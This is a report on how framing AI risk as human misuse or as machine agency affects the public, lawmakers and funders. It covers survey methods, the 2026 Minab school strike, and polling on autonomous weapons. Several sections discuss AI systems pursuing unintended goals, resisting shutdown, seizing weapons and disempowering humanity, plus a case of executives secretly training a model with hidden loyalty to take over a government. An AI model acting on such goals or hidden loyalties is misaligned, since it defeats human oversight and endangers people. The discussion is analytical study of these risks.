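# Framing AI Risk as Human Misuse or as Machine Agency: Effects on the Public, Lawmakers and Funders

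## What a frame is and how its effects are measured

Framing is the choice of which features of an issue to emphasize when describing it. Researchers in communication, political science and psychology study framing because people can respond differently to the same issue depending on how it is described. For example, a speaker discussing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can describe people using AI to do harm (the misuse frame) or an AI system doing harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend (the agency frame). Researchers can test whether that choice changes what the public, lawmakers and funders do, but the answer depends heavily on which effect they look for and which method they use.

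### The four functions of a frame

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) tried to define "frame", a word that much of the research literature had used loosely. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent in a text to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists presented certain civil wars abroad as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four things, and many sentences do none of them.

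What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman notes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news presented two remedies, war at once or sanctions with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly discussed, so it gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Similarly, a reader who sees only stories about criminals using chatbots will probably think of policing and access controls, and may never consider whether the system itself is safe to build.

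Finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Readers may remember a passing remark that fits their existing ideas and overlook a point the text stresses heavily. Entman uses "salience" to mean the prominence of a piece of information. From here on, this report uses the word as pollsters do, to mean how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important.

### Equivalence and emphasis

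In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme, whose outcome was certain, was chosen by 72% of subjects. In a second experiment its description read "400 people will die", which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

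An equivalence frame states the same facts in different words. An emphasis frame stresses different facts about the same issue. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of poverty, where a politician may stress that homelessness robs children of safe housing or that it raises the cost of emergency shelters. Both can be true, but they are different claims. Brugman and a colleague reviewed framing experiments in political communication and found that about nine in ten of the frames tested were emphasis frames.

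Most studies of AI messages also test emphasis. A story about a terrorist using a chatbot and a story about a system that resists shutdown describe different events, so they differ in more than wording. Experiments on anthropomorphic language (wording that gives a machine human capacities, such as deciding) come closer to testing equivalence, because researchers can change the verb while describing the same event.

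This makes results harder to interpret. If one text mentions an incident that its readers had never heard of, their answers may change because of the news rather than the frame. Brugman reports that some scholars would drop emphasis frames from framing research because their effects are also hard to separate from those of simply bringing a topic to mind. Equivalence frames have a milder form of the same problem, since a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, instead of saying that a third oppose it, hints at which side the speaker is on. The case for studying emphasis frames anyway is that politicians and journalists argue this way. An experiment on two rival warnings about AI can therefore be a fair guide to which one works better, even if it reveals little about why. The 50-point swing in the disease problem can't be used to predict how large the difference between the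 warnings will be.

### The ladder of outcomes

A frame can have effects at several levels. The lowest is belief, meaning what people take to be true or likely. Above it, in order, are concern (how worried people say they are), salience, stated willingness to act, and action itself, such as signing, calling, voting or donating. The highest is money or law, such as a grant, a budget line or a statute. Surveys can measure the lower levels cheaply, and most of the evidence is about those levels.

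The gap between belief and salience is wide for AI. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters, and nearly everyone who thought extinction was likely, did so without putting AI in their top two. A message that raised the share who think extinction is likely from 27% to 35% might not change the share who put AI among their top two issues.

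Part of the reason is that voters can believe any number of alarming claims, but an issue can become a new priority only by displacing an old one. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans agreed that AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The same month, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) put the share of registered voters who called AI very important to their vote at 44%, against 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. The 44% is far higher than The Argument's 6%, but Pew's respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, while The Argument's could choose only two.

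Question wording also causes trouble on the lower rungs. In 2025 the polling firm Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* tries to explain the difference. Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind. Among those who thought only of AI's effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among those who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People were not assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed to begin with, and Second Raven's post promotes the interview method behind the result. Still, respondents plainly think of different things when asked about "AI", and a frame may work largely by influencing which of those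 things they think of.

People who fear AI do not necessarily support a proposed law to regulate it, because they may think the law useless. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of how survey answers are related, linked the fear that AI may become uncontrollable with worry about misinformation and insufficient regulation. Support for legal regulation, however, depended largely on how adequate respondents thought policy was.

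The clearest test of the ladder comes from climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions proposed by experts, or to a control group that read a literary passage. Belief rose most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, when the intervention made climate change feel closer in time and place. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points, when participants wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. Willingness to share information online rose most, by 12.1%, when the intervention provoked negative emotion. The fourth outcome, tree planting, required work. Participants could screen pages of numbers, and each page they completed paid for a real tree. No intervention increased tree planting, and the three that had done best on the other outcomes all appeared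 to reduce it.

Some of that reduction may be due to the study's design. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, and people who have spent ten minutes on a letter may have no patience left for number screening. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the other interventions showed a positive effect on planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Even after that adjustment, nobody could have predicted the ranking for action from the ranking for belief. There is little reason to expect a closer match for AI messages. Laws and grants are further removed from belief than public action is, because they also depend on people who never took the survey, such as committee chairs, lobbyists and grant officers.

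### Research designs and their weaknesses

Most of what researchers know about framing comes from survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different texts and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers can be traced to the texts. The political scientist Michael Horowitz defended this method in a dispute over public attitudes to autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack). In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he argues that when everything else is held constant, researchers can be confident that the difference reflects the wording under test. Horowitz also compared each frame with an unframed version of the question, which many message tests don't do. Without such a baseline, a gap between two frames could mean that one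 raised concern or that the other lowered it.

The design can vary several features at once, which makes it a conjoint experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed people in seven countries hypothetical AI regulations that varied in aim (innovation or safety), governing body (public or private) and level of authority (national or international). This kind of experiment measures how much each feature affects people's judgment of the whole package. Message testers also use MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. MaxDiff ranks the messages but doesn't measure whether even the top-ranked one changes anyone's mind.

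The main weakness of survey experiments is that they are artificial. Participants read one text, usually once, with no opposing argument, and answer minutes later. Horowitz concedes that on a subject few people have thought about, answers may not reflect settled opinions. Weak opinions are easy to move, so an experiment on an obscure topic can exaggerate the effect the same message would have in a public debate. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran their survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing party attachments, whichever way the frame pointed. *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 political framing experiments by Amsalem and Zoizner, concludes that framing effects exist but are limited. AI is becoming less obscure and more contested, which is a reason to discount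 older experiments somewhat.

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions before and after an event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Among the 89 attendees who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose most among people who knew little about the subject, by 12 points on average. The average among the ten self-described experts fell slightly, although only two of them changed their answer.

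The usual weakness of this design, the lack of a control group, is serious here. About 180 people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them are absent from the matched results. Those who stayed had just spent an hour on the argument and could guess which answer the speaker hoped for. The speaker, Nate Soares, was also one of the two researchers. Nobody heard an equally long talk about terrorists and hackers, so the six points don't show whether a misuse message would have had a larger or smaller effect.

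In a dial test, viewers turn a dial up or down as they watch a speech or an advertisement, which records their reactions second by second. Dial tests are good at locating the sentence where approval drops. But they measure momentary approval, often from a small group, and people may enjoy hearing a line that doesn't change what they think the next day.

Field experiments randomly assign people to different frames in everyday settings. A charity might send two versions of an appeal to random halves of its mailing list and compare the donations. This measures what people do with real money when they don't know they are being studied. But few people respond to anything they are sent, so the samples must be very large, and the results hold for people like those on the list.

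In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a scandal, court ruling or accident exposes people to an issue. Researchers compare people before and after the event, or compare those it reached with those it did not. Real events can change opinion in ways that hypothetical questions miss. Jain points to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. But events often overlap and involve several frames, so researchers can seldom be sure which part of the story people reacted to.

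### Small effects and null results

Suppose a researcher gives 500 people a text with the misuse frame and another 500 a text with the agency frame. Afterwards, 50% of the first group and 55% of the second agree that the government should regulate AI more strictly. The gap is 5 points. Its margin of error at the 95% level is 1.96 times the square root of (0.50 × 0.50 / 500 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 6 points, so the interval runs from roughly −1 to +11 points. The data are compatible with no difference, and also with a difference large enough to matter to a campaign.

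By the usual standard, this researcher reports "no significant effect". Yet if the true gap is 5 points, a study of this size will miss it about two times in three. Studies of this size that do detect it will overstate it, because with 500 people per group only an observed gap of more than 6 points counts as significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap, the researcher needs about 1,560 people per group, and for a 2-point gap about 9,800. If the researcher looks only at a subgroup, such as Republicans, with 250 people per group, the margin of error grows to almost 9 points. Effects on rare actions are even harder to detect. If 1% of recipients donate after one letter and 1.2% after another, detecting the difference takes about 43,000 recipients per letter.

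So a null result from a small study is weak evidence that two frames work equally well. To support "no effect", a researcher needs a test that can favour it, and common tests cannot. Kestin and Soares, for example, reported likelihood ratios. Of the 35 attendees who changed their estimate, 29 moved up, a split 3,734 times more probable under the best-fitting rate of upward movement than under a coin toss. The best-fitting rate always matches the data at least as well as the coin toss does, so this kind of ratio can never favour the coin toss. A Bayes factor avoids the problem by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data. One hypothesis is that there is no effect, and the other is spread over a range of plausible effects chosen in advance, so a gap near zero can count in favour of no effect. If that range is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the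 two groups of 500 give a Bayes factor of only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of an effect, which is too weak to decide the question. Groups of 5,000 with no gap at all would give about 5 to 1 against an effect.

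## Human misuse and machine agency: the distinction and the cases that blur it

The misuse frame and the agency frame differ in whose intention the harm fulfils. In the misuse frame, the intention is a person's. A terrorist wants a pathogen, or a government wants to track its critics, and the AI system does what its user asks. In the agency frame, the intention is the machine's and not its makers'. A machine's "intention" here means only that it picks actions according to whether they lead to some outcome, as a chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate.

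A person or machine can cause harm while pursuing some other goal. Zhang (2026), in *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, describes two ways a superhuman system with the wrong objectives could kill people. It might act first to stop them from interfering, or it might use up resources they need to live, in which case their deaths would be a side effect. Similarly, a factory owner who knowingly poisons a river doesn't want the fish to die, but kills them in pursuit of something else. The distinction between misuse and machine agency therefore depends on whose goals the person or machine was pursuing when the harm occurred. Sometimes no such goal explains the harm, and then neither frame fits well.

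### Structural risk

In 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. An accident here means harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. This category is wider than the agency frame, which covers only accidents in which a system pursues the wrong goal, perhaps very competently. The car's crash falls outside that frame because the car had the intended goal but failed to achieve it.

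Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system malfunctioning. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and on one interpretation this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

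The parallel AI example in their article concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, a government with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, and the resulting war might not involve AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish misuse and accident risks from structural risks by imagining one agent behaving differently. If a would-be terrorist gives up, or an engineer takes more care, the risk of misuse or accident falls. Structural risk stays about the same, because others under the same pressure will do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

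A choice between misuse and machine agency leaves out structural risk, because each frame has a culprit and structural risk has no obvious one. Diagnosing a cause and making a moral judgement are two of Entman's four functions of a frame, and both are easier when the cause is a villain or a rogue machine. But calling a risk "structural" can also excuse people too easily. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Another participant observes that negligence falls between accident and misuse, since a negligent person doesn't want the harm but should have prevented it.

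### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a dictator sends armed drones to shoot protesters, and the drones obey. This is plainly misuse, and the misuse frame rightly focuses attention on the dictator and whoever sold the drones. But it can hide the fact that obedient drones remove a check on the dictator's power. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many people to agree, and some may refuse. The agency frame is little help, because the drones already do what their user wants, and research that made machines follow orders more reliably would strengthen the dictator.

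Neither the misuse frame nor the machine-agency frame explains why a dictator's neighbours would buy the same drones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Every government could reason this way, and they could all still end up with the weapons.

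Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and destroys it. The weapon was carrying out the task its makers gave it, but it misidentified the target. Because no person chose the bus, the strike can be described as the machine's decision to kill civilians. Errors of this kind are common. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because of camouflage. Describing the error as machine agency at least prompts people to ask how well engineers tested the weapon, but it leaves out the commander who sent it into a street full of buses, knowing the error rate. The misuse frame includes the commander, but it fits deliberate killing better than carelessness.

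Human decisions can cause an accident that looks like a machine's failure. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off, so a better vision system would not have saved the pedestrian. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

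In the third case, a misaligned system takes control of weapons that people built for their own wars and uses them for its own ends. *Limit intelligent weapons*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI safety, argues that governments should limit armed drones and robots now because of this possibility. One commenter replies that if operators can eventually stop the system, it will not kill everyone, and if they can never stop it, it could have acquired weapons without finding them ready-made. On this view, weapon limits might save many lives but would not affect the chance of extinction.

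Whether people can stop a system depends on the resources available to it as well as on the system itself, which the dilemma overlooks. A system that must first hire people or build a secret factory gives its opponents time to notice, as the post's author replies, while one that controls thousands of armed drones on its first day does not. The commenter's point holds for a system of overwhelming ability but is much weaker for a less capable one. The misuse frame draws attention to the decision to build the drones, but hides the fact that they would be dangerous even if every army behaved well. The agency frame makes that danger clear but draws attention away from the decision, and someone who thinks only about alignment may treat the drones as a side issue.

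In a final hypothetical case, five executives at an AI company secretly train its most capable system to obey them above everyone else, then use it to take over a government. This is misuse because they intend the harm. But the system is also misaligned for the company's other developers and its customers, who want it to obey the law. Testers looking for hidden goals might therefore find the secret loyalty, which is a reason to borrow methods from the agency side. Keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands would not prevent this takeover, because the executives already control the system. That remedy fits the usual picture of misuse, in which the threat is a criminal or terrorist outside the company. A warning that "humanity" may lose control to "AI" would also obscure the fact that a few executives would be taking control from most other people.

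### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 deaths, most of them children. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to suggest and rank targets. Maven drew on Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, though accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarizing documents.

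The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarizes the most detailed account, from officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years before the war. An analyst noted some of these changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Then negotiations collapsed, and planners had days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. US Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked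 at the site.

AI's role in this account is mainly a matter of what people expected it to do. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and assumed it would flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true, because staff may have counted on a check that the software was not making. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir built tools to make that check.

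A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so the missiles went where people sent them. No published evidence shows that anyone wanted to kill schoolchildren, or that Maven was pursuing a goal of its own. In the mission's view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which the mission considered a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If the mission is right, people can bear grave responsibility for a harm nobody intended, and a misuse frame limited to malice would leave those people out.

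Writers have nonetheless told the story as though the blame had to fall on either AI or the people using it. In March, Albergotti cleared AI in his headline, arguing that it would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, a partisan American newsletter published *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), whose text lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside over-reliance on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who say that the systems mostly worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Albergotti's verdict is too generous to AI because he wrote before the findings about over-reliance came out, while the two later headlines understate the responsibility of the people who used it.

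Minab is also weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than its fame suggests, because people approved the target. The underlying error is older than AI, though AI added speed. O'Connor compares the strike with an incident in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI used only to copy existing military tasks can produce such errors faster. Lewis thinks whether anyone checks the result matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

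The test from Zwetsloot and Dafoe gives a mixed result here. If the analyst's note had reached the main database, this school would probably have survived, since military experts told Albergotti that planners remove a target once they identify it as a school. But a more careful analyst in 2019 would not have given reviewers more time in 2026 or restored the nine missing members of the civilian-harm team, so another outdated record could have passed through the same process.

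### Catastrophe without agency

People often assume that misuse can cause terrible but limited harm, and that only a rogue machine could end humanity's prospects. This is partly because well-known arguments about existential risk feature machine agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes as its model a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans. They also have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would allow them to do (strategic awareness).

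Someone can accept that list and still deny that a single machine must have all three properties. The argument for catastrophe without agency runs as follows:

1. Taking power over humanity requires advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness.
2. These can be in different places. A person can make the plans and understand the politics while a machine does the hacking, persuasion or weapons design.
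3. Some people and institutions want power and plan for years to get it.
4. With a capable enough machine, such people could overcome everyone who resisted them and keep power permanently.
5. If nearly everyone permanently loses any say over the future, that is an existential catastrophe, even if the rulers live well.

An existential catastrophe could therefore happen even if no machine pursued a goal of its own. Premise 5 is true by the usual definition of existential risk, which includes permanent and drastic loss as well as extinction. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals, and people supplied the target, the intelligence and the timing.

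The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Past cases give some reason to doubt it, since Stuxnet damaged only some equipment and no human ruler has ever held power permanently. Defenders answer that advanced AI would differ from earlier weapons because one system could help with many kinds of task and its owner could copy it almost for free. It would also reduce a ruler's need for loyal generals and officials. But a small group can closely direct only a limited number of machines. To control the whole world, it would probably have to let them plan for themselves, and the risk would then involve machine agency again. The argument is stronger for a group that seizes one powerful state than for permanent rule over everyone.

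Another objection is that the person and the machine together still form a planning agent, so the argument merely moves the agency. That is correct, but the move has practical consequences. Police can arrest a person, and conspirators have to communicate with one another and with their machines, which leaves traces. A machine's unintended goal may leave no such traces. Alignment does not automatically solve the human version of the problem, because it matters whom the system is aligned with. A system that does exactly what its user wants is what a would-be tyrant needs, but one aligned with the law, or with the interests of people in general, might refuse to help.

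Some who make the argument add that misuse could cause a catastrophe sooner, because machines may become highly capable before they can plan. This reasoning was more persuasive when AI systems mostly answered questions. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, although planning a software project doesn't require the strategic awareness that Carlsmith has in mind.

Defenders of the agency frame mainly reply that misalignment can thwart well-meaning users too. If every user were honest and every government kept to the law, misuse would disappear, but a misaligned system would be just as dangerous. *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* attributes the danger to superhuman agents whose goals differ even slightly from human values, without anyone being malicious. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adds that such scenarios are the clearest cases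 of existential catastrophe and may be the hardest to avoid, since at the extreme they would be the default result of building very advanced AI. Misalignment could arise from ordinary engineering, without the intent and effort a tyrant would need to cause a catastrophe.

This is a good reason to treat misalignment as a separate problem, but good intentions do not remove structural risk either. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. A slower version starts with companies replacing workers with AI because their competitors do. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of income tax, so they have less reason to care what citizens want. The reply also does not show that misalignment is the more likely danger. That depends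 on how hard alignment turns out to be and how many people would try to seize power, and researchers disagree about both.

The argument also affects how to interpret experiments that compare the two frames. If readers find extinction caused by rogue AI more alarming than criminals using chatbots, the difference in death toll may be the reason. A fairer experiment would keep the stakes equal. For example, both texts could describe the same permanent loss of freedom, imposed in one by a dictator with obedient machines and in the other by the machines themselves.

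### The remedies each frame suggests

The misuse frame directs attention to what people can buy, use or get away with. The agency frame directs attention to how developers build and test systems, and whether anyone can stop those systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further and suggests using non-agentic AI as a safeguard and limiting what systems know and can do. The table shows the main proposals and what each leaves unsolved.

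| Remedy | Frame | How it could reduce harm | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to powerful models | Misuse | Keeps dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists | Abuse by insiders; misalignment |
| Export controls on chips and weapons | Misuse | Makes it costlier for hostile states to build or buy | Abuse by the states that impose the controls |
| Treaties on autonomous weapons | Misuse | Lets rival states hold back together | Cheating; systems that don't need such weapons |
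| Alignment research | Agency | Brings what a system pursues closer to what people want | Users who want to do harm |
| AI without goals of its own | Agency | Gives useful answers without pursuing ends | People who misuse the answers |
| Powers to shut systems down | Agency | Lets people stop a system that goes wrong | Owners who refuse; systems able to resist |
| Pauses in development | Agency | Gives researchers time to solve alignment | Companies and countries that carry on |
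| Testing before release | Mainly agency, also misuse | Reveals unintended goals and dangerous abilities | Problems that appear only in use |
| Security for models and weapons | Both | Keeps out thieves and rogue systems | Abuse by authorized users |
| Independent checks on high-stakes decisions | Both | Gives someone the time and duty to challenge a mistake | Pressure to skip the check |

Some of these remedies work against each other. Strict access limits lower the risk from terrorists, but they raise the risk from the five executives because they leave the most powerful systems with a few companies and governments. Making machines reliably obedient reduces the chance that one goes rogue, but it also makes drones more useful to a dictator. A country that pauses alone may fall behind, so a pause needs the kind of joint agreement that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend for structural risks.

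People also disagree about whether success on one side would help the other. A treaty on autonomous weapons might give governments practice in agreeing on limits for AI, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* doubts it. The commenter expects such a treaty to improve neither the military use of machine learning nor the development of more general AI, and worries that it would use up the goodwill governments and companies have for global rules. Security and independent checks avoid much of this dispute, because they are worth having whichever danger turns out to be greater. A second look at the Minab target, by someone with time to compare old and new satellite images, would have been useful whether the outdated record came from a person or a machine.

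## What the public thinks of automated weapons

Autonomous weapons have been a popular image of dangerous AI for more than a decade. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a ban on them. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of palm-sized drones find people by their faces and kill them. The campaign's name suggests robots that act on their own, but the drones in the film do what unknown attackers want. A weapons frame (a description of AI risk that centres on automated weapons) can therefore suggest either misuse or machine agency.

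Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, explain that the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". If polls show that most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the law already supports a ban. Much of the research therefore tests how firm public opposition is. None of the experiments directly compares fear of human misuse with fear of machine agency, though several help to separate the two.

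### Opposition and its reasons

In December 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinates the campaign that paid for the poll, 61% opposed such weapons and 22% supported them. Views on autonomy can't be separated from views on weapons with a plain question like this. Horowitz points out that someone who opposes all weapons may oppose autonomous ones simply because they are weapons.

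In May 2013, a month after the campaign began, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling firm YouGov and asked them to explain their views. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that 55% opposed the weapons, 39% strongly, and that nearly 20% were unsure. Opposition reached 73% among active-duty military personnel, but they make up only about half of 1% of American adults, so that figure probably comes from very few respondents.

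When Carpenter let people answer in their own words, opponents of automated weapons mentioned malfunctions, machines' lack of conscience, the difficulty of telling civilians from combatants, and the loss of human control. Some also feared that dictators would use the weapons to violate human rights more efficiently. Only this last fear is plainly about misuse. Malfunctions and mistaking civilians for combatants are accidents, and "loss of human control" could mean anything from a faulty sensor to a machine with goals of its own.

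Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Few showed concern for foreign civilians, and almost nobody thought autonomous weapons might reduce war crimes, according to an analysis of the answers published by Good Authority, a political science site. Some proponents make that argument, and the journalist Zack Beauchamp thought it might be the most important question in the debate, but it had barely reached the public.

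Critics accused the campaign of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people. To test this, Carpenter varied the wording at random. Half her respondents read about "lethal robots", which sound like soldiers, and half read a drier description of weapons. A later question named either a campaign to stop "killer robots" or one to ban "fully autonomous weapons". Neither change in wording made a significant difference.

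Carpenter's test comes close to testing equivalence, but with about 500 people per version she could easily have missed a five-point difference. Still, if the label had produced most of the opposition, she would have seen a difference, so the charge of scaremongering looks weak.

Kevin Young and Carpenter (2018) then examined whether science fiction was responsible. As they explain in Good Authority, they asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they had just answered questions about it.

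That last result concerns a small subgroup, and the experiment did not randomly assign people's science fiction viewing habits. Enthusiasts may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The experiment also tested only a brief reminder of films, which is much weaker than watching one, so it did not measure how *Slaughterbots* affected the opinions of people who saw it.

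### How circumstances change support

The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz began with an experiment that Horowitz published in 2016. He accepted that most people disliked autonomous weapons in the abstract, and asked whether they would still dislike them if the weapons seemed necessary. Some participants read a justification for the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives, while others read none.

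*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, reports that support for automated weapons reached 61% when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than existing weapons. Support was 41% when they were described as offensive and no better than existing weapons. It also rose when other countries or violent groups were said to be developing them. Among participants who read no such description, 38% were in favour and 48% against. Most of the 20-point gap therefore came from the favourable description raising support, since the less favourable one left it close to 38%.

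Carpenter objected that Horowitz had led people to their answers. More people will accept a weapon if they are told that it works and saves soldiers, but she thought this revealed little about their conscience. No participant read about a weapon that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She compared the experiment to asking about torture after describing a captive who knows where a bomb is hidden. Some people will say yes but may still believe that torture is wrong. In her view, researchers should ask a neutral question and then let people explain their answers.

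Horowitz replied that he had argued that opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context, so it was too early to say that they violated the public conscience. He had never claimed to measure that conscience. He had told some participants that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, so not every description was favourable. He had not described them as definitely worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without being told anything bad about them. He suspected that such a description would increase opposition further. He also doubted that open-ended questions were neutral, since people often struggle to put moral attitudes into words.

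Carpenter has the better case on the legal question. People can hold a moral objection and still set it aside when told that soldiers will otherwise die. But the public will rarely judge autonomous weapons in the abstract. Governments that want these weapons will say that they protect troops and that enemies have them, and Horowitz's experiment is a better guide to how people will respond to those arguments. Its weakness is that it mostly tested one side's arguments.

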